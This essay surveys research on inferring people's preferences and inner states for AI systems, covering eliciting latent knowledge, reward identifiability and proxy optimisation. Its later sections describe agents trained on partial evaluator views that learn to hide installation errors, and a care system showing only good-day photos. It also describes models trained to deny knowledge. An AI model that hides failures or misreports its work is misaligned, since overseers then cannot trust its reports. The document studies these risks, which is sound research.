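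de Blanc's program assigns each new cell a mixture of old cells, together with a map in the other direction. It chooses them so that each model, translated through the maps, predicts the movements and sights that the other predicts. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the cells next to the ends to the old middle cells. The new middle cell came out as a mixture of the two old middle cells in almost equal parts. The machine should therefore still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

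If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the map would have given full value to the new second cell and about half to the middle one, which the builder might not have wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes too slow for large ontologies.

The corridor is also an easy case because the machine can detect when it has reached an end. The method matches states using only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. If pleasure and politeness produced the same smiles and led to the same behaviour, the method would have no basis for matching a state in the new model to pleasure rather than politeness.

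Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Wentworth's essay, thinks the problem looks worse than it is because his idealised person never changes their model, whereas real people learn. She proposes that a person has a basic model that includes a reward for each of its states but leaves open much of how the world works. Every hypothesis the person considers is a more detailed version of this model, with a map from its states to the basic ones. Each detailed state has the same reward as the basic state it maps to.

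The daughter's basic model might have only two states, one in which her mother is happy and one in which she is unhappy. One hypothesis could describe her mother's mood in terms of brain chemistry and another in terms of company, sleep and appetite, but each would have to specify which of its states count as happy. The daughter could then change her mind about what causes her mother's mood without changing what she wants.

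Kosoy argues that a helpful machine should start from the person's prior, meaning the hypotheses the person begins with and the probability of each. Kosoy says the machine could still do better than the person because it can observe and do different things, and can use a computer to consider hypotheses the person could not.

The basic model never changes, however, so someone whose basic model included ghosts would have to reconcile every discovery with their existence. Kosoy also leaves open what such a learner is guaranteed to achieve when two hypotheses predict the same observations. The daughter would face this problem if the hypothesis that her mother was content and the hypothesis that her mother was hiding her misery both predicted every photograph.

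Demski agrees that the machine should learn a person's beliefs as well as their values. Otherwise it might carry out plans that make sense only if you accept beliefs the person distrusts. A person who trusts the machine's science loses nothing, because a machine using that person's beliefs would still rely on the science. Since people's actual beliefs are often poor, Demski wants the machine to use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

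He applies the same idea to variables that a person can't define exactly. Someone might trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgment of who is depressed over their own. Similarly, they could accept a machine's estimate of depression if they had reason to believe it was accurate. The machine should not aim to agree with the person's own estimate, because it could produce that agreement by deceiving them.

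This gives the machine a goal even when its model differs from the person's. But somebody still has to work out what the person would believe on reflection, and the person could be wrong to trust the machine.

A simpler objection is that a machine fluent in English already has the concept of happiness, so people can tell it what they mean. One critic imagines a person and an alien talking until they both understand human happiness in the same way, although the alien doesn't care about it. The critic concludes that finding a shared concept and getting the machine to act on it are separate problems, and that fluency in English largely solves the first.

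Wentworth accepts that a machine may have variables that match a person's concept, but argues that engineers must still identify those variables before they can build a reward from them. His example is a machine trained to maximise how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it if the machine designs a fusion power generator. The machine may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

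Current language models make this objection stronger than it was in 2020, at least for ordinary concepts. But a model's output about someone's happiness could still come either from its own representation of the situation or from a prediction of what a person would say about it.

### Asking the machine what it knows

The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to train a machine to tell people what it knows about facts that nobody can see. In its main example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must in some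 sense have worked out that the thief would do this.

Engineers could add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple cases in which people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and answers from that.
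- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

Both give the same correct answers in the simple cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. They disagree when a thief has fooled the camera, which is when the owner most needs a true answer. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator will fit the data better, because it copies those mistakes.

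The daughter's machine could have the same fault. If she asked whether her mother was happy, a direct translator would answer from whatever the machine had worked out about her mother, while a human simulator would tell her what she would have concluded from the photograph. Happiness is also a harder subject than the diamond. The report covers only plain facts about the world and sets aside borderline cases. People labelling moods will probably disagree and make mistakes more often than people checking for a diamond, and those mistakes favour the simulator.

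Christiano and colleagues proposed several remedies and looked for a case in which each would fail. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the videos truthfully. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning a human could do. The second kind of reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Engineers could instead penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a human mind. But if the predictor's own model is large enough, translating is more complicated than the simulation. Penalising reporters that take a long time to compute an answer looked more promising, though the researchers could not show that it would always work.

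They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or understand clearly why the problem is hard. Since then, researchers have found some ways to recover information that a model does not state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. The researchers could check the results because they had planted the facts themselves, which nobody can do with the truth about someone's happiness.

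Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that does this without examples of correct descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an experimenter who marks a description true or false has either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumed it is already solved. The study therefore tests only descriptions that can be checked against the visible transcript, and leaves open whether descriptions of the model's hidden states are accurate.

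*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier evidence that signals inside a language model can predict whether a claim is true even when the model's text is misleading. The paper proposes training models under evaluators of varying quality, then asking the trained models for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If this worked, the daughter's machine might learn what a careless visitor, a nurse and a close friend would each notice, and generalise to what someone who missed nothing would conclude. But it would have to extrapolate beyond every evaluator used in its training.

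ARC has meanwhile turned to finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director writes that the goal is to use these explanations to detect and correct misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its builders did not intend.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why correct labels might not be enough to make a system honest. It proves that a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, so trainers who evaluate answers correctly do reward honesty. But it also proves that, even if every evaluation during training is correct, a training method cannot guarantee an honest system if it does not favour some robustly capable systems over others. The result does not show that dishonest systems are likely, or that a method that favours honest systems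 for some other reason would fail.

The same paper asks how a system can honestly answer a question about a variable that matches nothing in its model. A machine with no ghosts in its model can answer that there are none. The right answer is less clear when a daughter asks whether her mother is depressed and the machine's model contains only poor sleep, low appetite and loneliness, each making the others worse.

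## What can be learned about preferences from behaviour

A system can record what a person does without asking them anything. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what an observer could infer from an unlimited record of this kind. They call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. A person's rewards are usually not identifiable from behaviour, and the problem gets worse as the observer assumes less about the person.

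### A rational person with accurate beliefs

The easiest case is a late-night viewer who always maximises long-run reward and knows what each choice leads to. On any day this viewer is either rested or tired, and in the evening they either watch videos or go to bed. Watching leaves them tired the next day, and going to bed leaves them rested. The discount β is 0.9, so the next day counts for nine-tenths as much as today. Here are two sets of rewards that the viewer might have:

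| Day and evening | Enjoys videos, hates being tired | Dislikes videos, doesn't mind being tired |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, then watches | 3 | −1.5 |
| Rested, then goes to bed | 0 | 0 |
| Tired, then watches | −2 | −1.5 |
| Tired, then goes to bed | −5 | 0 |

A viewer who enjoys videos gains 3 by watching but loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from being tired the next day, a net loss of 1.5. A viewer who dislikes videos loses 1.5 immediately by watching. Both therefore go to bed every night instead of watching. If their choices are partly random and follow the formula that converts score differences into probabilities, both watch on 18 per cent of evenings. An analyst could not tell them apart even with a longer record of the same kind of evening.

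The right-hand column comes from the left-hand one by reward shaping. Pick any number h(s) for each state s, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in that state with

r(s, a) + β × (average h of the next state) − h(s).

In the table, h is 0 for rested and −5 for tired. The amount added for reaching a state is subtracted one period later, with the same discount, so the long-run total changes only by the h of the starting state, which no choice can affect. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999). Rescaling the rewards is harmless, as it was for the utility numbers of gambles, but shaping can change the rewards from those of someone who enjoys videos to those of someone who dislikes them.

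The difference matters when circumstances change. On holiday the viewer can lie in, so watching no longer leaves them tired. The one who enjoys videos watches on 95 per cent of evenings, and the one who dislikes them still watches on 18 per cent. An analyst who had fitted the wrong column would mispredict how often the viewer watches on holiday. Either column would give the right prediction if adverts made each video worth 1 less, because both viewers would cut their watching to 8 per cent of evenings. Rawat and Rust cite research on which predictions hold for every reward function that fits the data.

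Economists often choose among the candidates by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. For example, an analyst might assume that going to bed is worth 0 whether the viewer is rested or tired. This selects the right-hand column, so if the viewer's true rewards are those in the left-hand column, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the viewer dislikes videos. Some such assumptions are easier to defend. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serial fiction and set the reward for abandoning a series to zero from then on.

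Watching the person in different circumstances is better, where possible. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that someone's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. Ordinary weeks and a holiday would be enough for the viewer in the table, if the analyst already knew β and how random the viewer's choices were.

The randomness also has more than one explanation. Economists usually assume that each option comes with a small bonus or penalty that the person feels but the observer cannot see. Many engineers instead assume that the person values variety in their choices for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of these assumptions produce identical behaviour. On the economists' assumption, the viewer watched on the evenings when a video was worth a tired morning, so blocking the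 video would have made them worse off. If random choices are errors, as other models assume, blocking it would have helped.

### When the person's beliefs are unknown too

So far the analyst has known what the viewer expected to happen. But different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. One viewer loses 5 on a tired day but blames tired mornings on work, and thinks a late night has only a 20 per cent chance of causing them. Watching is worth 3 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 2.1 to this viewer. Another viewer knows that a late night always leaves them tired but loses only 1 when it does, so watching is worth 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 to them. Both watch on 89 per cent of evenings.

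Economists commonly deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual odds. An analyst who assumed this would conclude that both viewers lose only 1 on a tired day. That is correct for the well-informed viewer, but the analyst has mistaken the other viewer's false belief for a weak preference. If the analyst learned what that viewer believed, the estimate would rise from 1 to 5.

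In the two-state example, the log shows how often the viewer watches when rested and how often when tired. From these two numbers, the analyst wants to infer nine others: four rewards, four beliefs about the next day, and β. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour cannot determine all nine without further restrictions.

One restriction is to fix the reward in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which economists wanted to learn how servers believed serve direction affected their chance of winning a game. The economists could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also assumed that the server's beliefs followed a formula of a particular form. They could then infer those beliefs from where players served at each score. An evening at home has no such obvious reward, so an analyst studying the late-night viewer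 would have to guess the reward or learn it some other way.

Information can sometimes help tell the two viewers apart. If someone convinces the misinformed viewer that late nights always leave them tired, the value of watching falls from 2.1 to −1.5, and they watch on 18 per cent of evenings instead of 89. The viewer who already knew this keeps watching as often as before.

### Planners and rewards

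These results all assume a rational person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, with values from −1 to 1, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias.

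A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if putting the reward function into the planner produces that person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the person's environment works. This observer can already predict every action and would learn nothing from watching longer. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether only one such pair of planner and reward function is compatible with the person.

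It does not. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three odd pairs that fit any policy, including that of the late-night viewer who plays another video and complains at breakfast:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** Every action is worth 0. The planner produces the viewer's actual behaviour whatever reward function it receives. On this account the viewer wants nothing and acts from habit.
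- **Greedy planner, reward for whatever the viewer does.** Playing the video at half past midnight is worth 1 and going to bed then is worth 0. Complaining at breakfast is worth 1 and keeping quiet is worth 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so the viewer always gets exactly what they want.
- **Anti-greedy planner, the same rewards negated.** Playing the video is worth −1 and going to bed is worth 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the viewer always does what they least want to do.

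Most people would prefer a fourth account, in which the viewer values sleep above another video but gives too much weight to the present. All four accounts fit the viewer's policy perfectly, but a helpful system should act very differently under each. It should do nothing for the indifferent viewer, bring more videos to the greedy one, and reverse everything the anti-greedy one does. Only the fourth clearly supports helping the viewer get to bed earlier.

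Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly a system could do without knowing the reward function. The regret of a plan is the reward that the best plan would have earned minus the reward that this plan earns. For any plan π that the system follows,

largest regret of π over all reward functions ≥ ½ × largest regret of any plan under any reward function.

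The reason is simple when every reward function has an opposite, which reverses the sign of every plan's score. Suppose the best plan scores 10 and the worst scores −10 under one reward function. A plan that scores x falls short of the best by 10 − x. Under the opposite reward function, the best score is also 10 but this plan scores −x, so it falls short by 10 + x. The two shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more.

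This worst-case bound rules out any guarantee, based on behaviour alone, that an assistant will do well. It gives no reason to expect a real assistant to do as badly as the worst case, since an assistant with a sensible guess about what people like may do well.

### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

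A program that describes a compatible pair can produce the person's policy with one short addition, an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. For example, a program for the viewer's policy can be extended to describe the greedy pair by adding two short instructions, one to return a reward of 1 when an action matches the policy and another to pick the action with the highest reward. All three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

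A sensible pair would probably need a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair describing a shopper would have to include the sizes of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes. They conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex, but do not prove it.

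The conjecture could be false. If people's minds do combine wants with planning, the shortest program for someone's policy might already contain both parts, and a program for a sensible pair would then be only slightly longer. But programs for the odd pairs would still be about as short, so simplicity would not identify the sensible one.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any compatible pair and add an instruction to the planner to reverse the signs back, the new pair produces the same behaviour and its program is almost the same length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether the viewer likes sleep and pursues it imperfectly or hates sleep and avoids it imperfectly.

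The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the two-character program "00" and every other pair has a very long one. Changing languages alters these lengths by at most a fixed amount, but the designer can make that amount as large as they like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their proof to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or attaching a zero reward, need only short programs. They think reasonable languages meet this condition, although researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A designer could choose a language that makes human wants easy to describe, but would first have to know what human wants look like.

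Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the indifferent pair, whose program runs about as fast as the policy's. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the zero reward, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would not exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

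### Assumptions that could settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards a person is likely to have.

The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational. This excludes the anti-greedy pair, but not the other two if "nearly rational" means having low regret. The greedy viewer has zero regret because they always receive the highest possible reward, and the indifferent viewer has zero regret because every option is worth the same to them. An observer would also need to assume something about rewards, for example that sleep has a similar value on similar nights whatever the viewer ends up doing.

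Assuming that people are nearly rational can also mislead an observer about their preferences. Many methods assume that people make random mistakes, and that serious mistakes are rarer. A viewer who makes the mistake of staying up too late every night does not fit this pattern, so these methods will treat the mistake as a preference. Evans and colleagues built particular biases into their models, including short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the present, and inferred these biases and the person's preferences together. This can work for the late-night viewer if the models include the viewer's actual bias.

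An observer could also trust some of what people say, such as the breakfast remark, which seems to show that the viewer wanted to sleep. But speaking is also behaviour, so the viewer's policy already includes the remark, and the anti-greedy pair fits it as something the viewer did not want to say. To use the remark as evidence, the observer must assume that people who speak sincerely, in certain conditions, usually report their wants correctly.

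The observer must then choose the conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. An observer who trusted considered statements would have to decide which of these participants' statements were the considered ones, those made before the argument or those made after it.

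People's judgements of one another could also supply the assumption. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and friends who know the viewer may agree that the midnight video is a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, since the proofs apply to human observers too. But a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people tend to overlook their own biases. A system that learned from such judgements would reproduce the views of whoever made them.

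Data alone cannot justify any of these assumptions, because every compatible pair predicts the same actions and the same words. Suppose an engineer tests the assumption that morning remarks are sincere by asking the viewer, "Did you mean that?", and the viewer says yes. Every compatible pair predicted that answer, including the ones in which the remark was false. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

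Their proof covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour, not from evidence about the brain. A neuroscientist might find one process that ranks outcomes and another that picks actions. They would still have to explain why the ranking process represents what the viewer wants, but that may be easier to defend than an assumption about every possible planner. Another proposal is to treat apparent biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann reject it because it would require people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

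The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour produces high regret. Under a sensible pair, a manipulative advert that makes someone buy a useless gadget would override their reward function. Under the greedy pair, buying the gadget counts as wanting it, so no advert could be manipulative.

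### People who are still learning what they like

The usual methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Someone new to a film site may try comedies, documentaries and thrillers before finding that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one.

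In one model, the person's average regret per choice falls towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by guessing that the person most wants whatever they chose last time. If the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T), because the observer repeats the person's mistakes one step later and may make one more at the start.

The observer cannot be sure of learning the rewards themselves. Someone who has always chosen thrillers might enjoy comedies almost as much or might hate them, and their choices would be the same in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is a learner of this kind for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of choices.

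Their other model gives a better result. The person picks each option with a probability that depends on how good they currently think it is, and their estimates approach the truth over time. If their choices follow the same formula as before, someone who settles into picking thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent values thrillers one point more. Once the total of the rewards is fixed, the observer can recover them by counting how often the person chooses each option, and the early mistakes matter less as the record grows. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that the observer could also achieve certain guarantees about the person's choice probabilities and best option.

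A person who still sometimes chooses the second-best film can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does, but only if their lapses follow the pattern the model assumes. Both models also assume that people eventually learn what is good for them. Their guarantees therefore don't cover a viewer who keeps making the same mistake every night, which is the case where a system would most need them.

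### Archives, questions and experiments

Even years of someone's diaries and messages, which are far richer evidence than a viewing log, may not be enough for an assistant to determine which action the person prefers. Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove this in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*. They consider two possible worlds that would produce any given archive with the same probability, but in which the person prefers different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds, however long the archive is.

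The procedure is given the same kind of archive in both worlds, so it recommends each action with the same probability in both. The probabilities of recommending the two worlds' preferred actions add up to at most 1, so the lower one can't exceed one half. For example, if the procedure recommends one world's preferred action with probability 0.7, it can recommend the other's with probability at most 0.3.

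Alpay and Alpay give the example of a diarist who is considering whether to join a church. The archive records warm feelings about a shared meal, but the diarist has not yet expressed a preference about joining. More descriptions of that meal cannot show whether the diarist wants to join, so their decision rule returns "unresolved". They distinguish this result from advice to wait, because waiting is itself an action that the diarist may or may not prefer.

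The result holds only if the two worlds produce the same archives. Alpay and Alpay do not show how often real archives fail to settle a preference in this way, and many diaries probably contain the answer. They also say that an intervention, a justified restriction on the possible worlds, or a reliable statement from the person could settle it. For example, the diarist could say whether they want to join.

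Questions and experiments are less useful for the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The viewer who enjoys videos and the one who dislikes them would behave differently on holiday, so observing the holiday could distinguish them. The greedy and anti-greedy accounts predict the same behaviour on holiday, at work, and in any experiment. They also predict the same answers to questions, so answers help only if the observer has a reason to think they are reliable. Alpay and Alpay describe their proposition as a restricted version of the earlier problem. This milder problem may be more common in practice, and asking people is an easy way to address it.

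### When an agent makes the choice

All these results assume that the person being studied made the choices. If an AI assistant picks the viewer's videos, the viewing log records the assistant's decisions, and an analyst who fits a reward function to that log may learn the assistant's objective instead of the viewer's preferences.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, examine what this would mean for income tax. Economists often estimate how a tax affects people's welfare from how their incomes respond to it. When workers choose their own hours, they stop at the point where another hour's pay is just worth the effort, so a small change in hours from there makes almost no difference to their welfare. An AI agent that follows a hidden rule may stop at a different point.

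Suppose an agent sets the same 40-hour week for two workers on the same pay. One would have chosen 35 hours and the other 45. A small tax rise leads the agent to cut both to 39 hours. Apart from the tax they pay, the cut makes the first worker better off and the second worse off, but the government sees the same drop in income from both.

Zhang and colleagues call the missing quantity the execution wedge, which is the value to the worker of the extra after-tax pay from earning a little more, minus the burden of the extra effort. It is zero for workers who choose well for themselves, negative for those whose agent has them working too much, and positive for those whose agent has them working too little. They construct cases in which all the usual tax statistics are the same but the effects on welfare differ. Each case varies either the agents' rule or the workers' preferences and keeps the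 other the same.

The researchers also compared five AI models in 4,500 runs. Each model chose among options that listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and a score. When told to serve the user faithfully, the models picked the option with the highest score in essentially every run. When given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly still picked that option, GLM mostly picked options with lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly picked options with higher incomes, and Qwen deviated in both directions. The researchers designed the scores themselves and no real workers took part, so the experiment does not show how agents would affect anyone's welfare. But it suggests that an observer could not correct for delegation by assuming that all agents err in the same direction.

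If a government knew the execution wedge, it could estimate the welfare effect of a small tax change. If it knew only a range for the wedge, it could still estimate a range for the effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that audits and records of how agents make decisions would help. Those records could show which rule an agent followed, but calculating the wedge also requires knowing how much the worker values pay and free time.

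## What happens when a system maximises a target that omits the inner state

A company that cannot work out a viewer's preferences from behaviour still has to give its recommendation system something to maximise. It usually picks a quantity it logs, such as viewing time, and leaves out how the viewer feels. Whether this harms the viewer depends on what else the system changes while increasing that quantity.

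### A target that covers only part of what matters

Suppose a viewer has 10 units of time and energy each day to divide between enjoyment that shows up on the log (a) and rest that nobody records (b). The system maximises a, but the viewer's welfare is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less welfare than the one before.

| Enjoyment on the log (a) | Unrecorded rest (b) | Welfare |
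|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to a = 5, enjoyment and welfare rise together, so a company that ran a trial over that range would conclude that its target worked. After that, welfare falls while the target keeps rising. The last step in the table raises the target by less than 1 per cent and lowers welfare by 2.29.

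Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this has to happen. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which the person cares about, and assume the following:

- Welfare U is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. More of anything uses up room.
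- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous, depends on fewer than L attributes, and strictly increases with each of those.
- The system moves continuously through possible states and pushes the proxy as close as it can get to its highest possible value, or up without limit if it has none.

They call optimisation u-costly if it must bring welfare down to u or lower in the long run. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its maximum without settling there, welfare must keep returning towards u or lower.) Their theorem is that these two statements are equivalent:

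1. For every number u, the possible states with welfare of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
2. For every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, there is a level B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever that attribute's lowest possible value is below B.

The viewer's welfare meets the first condition. For example, a is between 2 and 8 on every possible day with welfare of at least 2.77. The loss also depends on how far rest can fall. If closing the site at one in the morning kept rest from dropping below 3, the system would stop at a = 7, where welfare is 3.04. The viewer would then be better off than at a = 2, even though the target still ignored rest.

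Diminishing returns also matter. If a unit of enjoyment always made up for a lost unit of rest, welfare would be a + b, which stays at 10 however much rest the system trades for enjoyment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's sensitivity, the welfare gained from a little more of it divided by the room the extra takes up. For the viewer, the sensitivities are 1/a for enjoyment and 1/b for rest. At a = 2 they are 0.5 and 0.125, at a = 5 they are equal, and at a = 9.9 they are about 0.1 and 10. The first condition holds whenever three things are true: each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and falls towards zero, U and C are each a sum of one term per attribute, and every attribute takes up at least some fixed amount of room per unit.

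"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the target. As the system maximises that target, total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the fall.

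### Protecting what the target omits

One remedy is to let the system's instructions refer to the full state of the world and require it to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in welfare, provided that the proxy ranks states as the person would with the omitted attributes held fixed. For a viewer at a = 2 and b = 8, the system could not raise a, because all 10 units are already in use. For a viewer at a = 2 and b = 6, it could raise a to 4, because 2 units are unused. But the system would have to recognise and protect attributes that nobody had listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to do reliably.

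The other remedy is to correct the target repeatedly. At regular intervals, the person sees how the world has changed and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. This alone doesn't guarantee that welfare will rise, because the system might sacrifice a lot of rest for slightly more enjoyment before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. If the proxy also covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough steps are certain to raise welfare.

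For the viewer at a = 2, enjoyment has the higher sensitivity, so it is the right target until a reaches 5. An operator who checks after each added unit can stop there, where welfare is highest. If the system adds seven units between checks, it reaches a = 9 before the operator checks. Welfare is then 2.20, and the viewer is worse off than at the start.

Combining the two remedies does better still. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. The proof also assumes some smoothness conditions and that returns never increase.

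All the versions with repeated correction assume that the person can see the omitted attributes at each check and knows how much each one matters. When the omitted attribute is an inner state, the operator has to use one proxy to correct another. For example, an operator could ask the viewer about rest, but the viewer's answer is also a proxy.

### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

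The people who compare answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback often see only part of what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what a system learns from such evaluators. In their model, an evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and prefers whatever looks better on average under that belief. Training treats these judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it rewards behaviour that looks good to the evaluator.

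The main example is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is a penalty for hiding it.

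When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks there is a probability p_H that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it stopped after the drivers. The log therefore looks worth

1 − p_H × (5 + r).

The evaluator judges a visible failure to be worth exactly −4, so hiding a failure earns a better judgement whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). When r = 1, the threshold is 83 per cent, so an evaluator who is 80 per cent sure that the agent is hiding something still rewards it for hiding.

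Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and p_H is one half.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average | Average as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements selects the policy in the second row. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent makes the evaluator overestimate it by more on average than a reference policy does, and also looks better overall. The reference policy here is the truly best one. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything.

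An evaluator's suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time and p_H is 0.9. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the short log makes stopping look worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying CUDA with errors showing is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its performance but earns a lower true reward.

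In their other example, the agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, a package called NumPy. With the default settings, the log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A detailed log would prove success, but the user dislikes reading it, and this costs r. If p is the chance of success and p_D is the evaluator's confidence that a silent log means NumPy is there, the threshold is

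q = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, q is 0.3. If p_D is higher, the agent learns to skip the installation and let the evaluator assume that it happened. If p_D is lower, it learns to produce the detailed log that nobody wants. The agent doesn't learn the best choice, a quiet installation, at any level of trust, because skipping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

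Lang and colleagues prove a general theorem, assuming that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy would not have looked best, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result depends on the evaluator not knowing how the agent tends to behave, since an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's policy exactly could score it correctly on average without reading the log.

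The daughter who judges her mother's care by a weekly photograph is a similar evaluator. A care system trained on her ratings might send photographs only from good days. If gaps between photographs made her suspicious, it might wake her mother every afternoon to take one.

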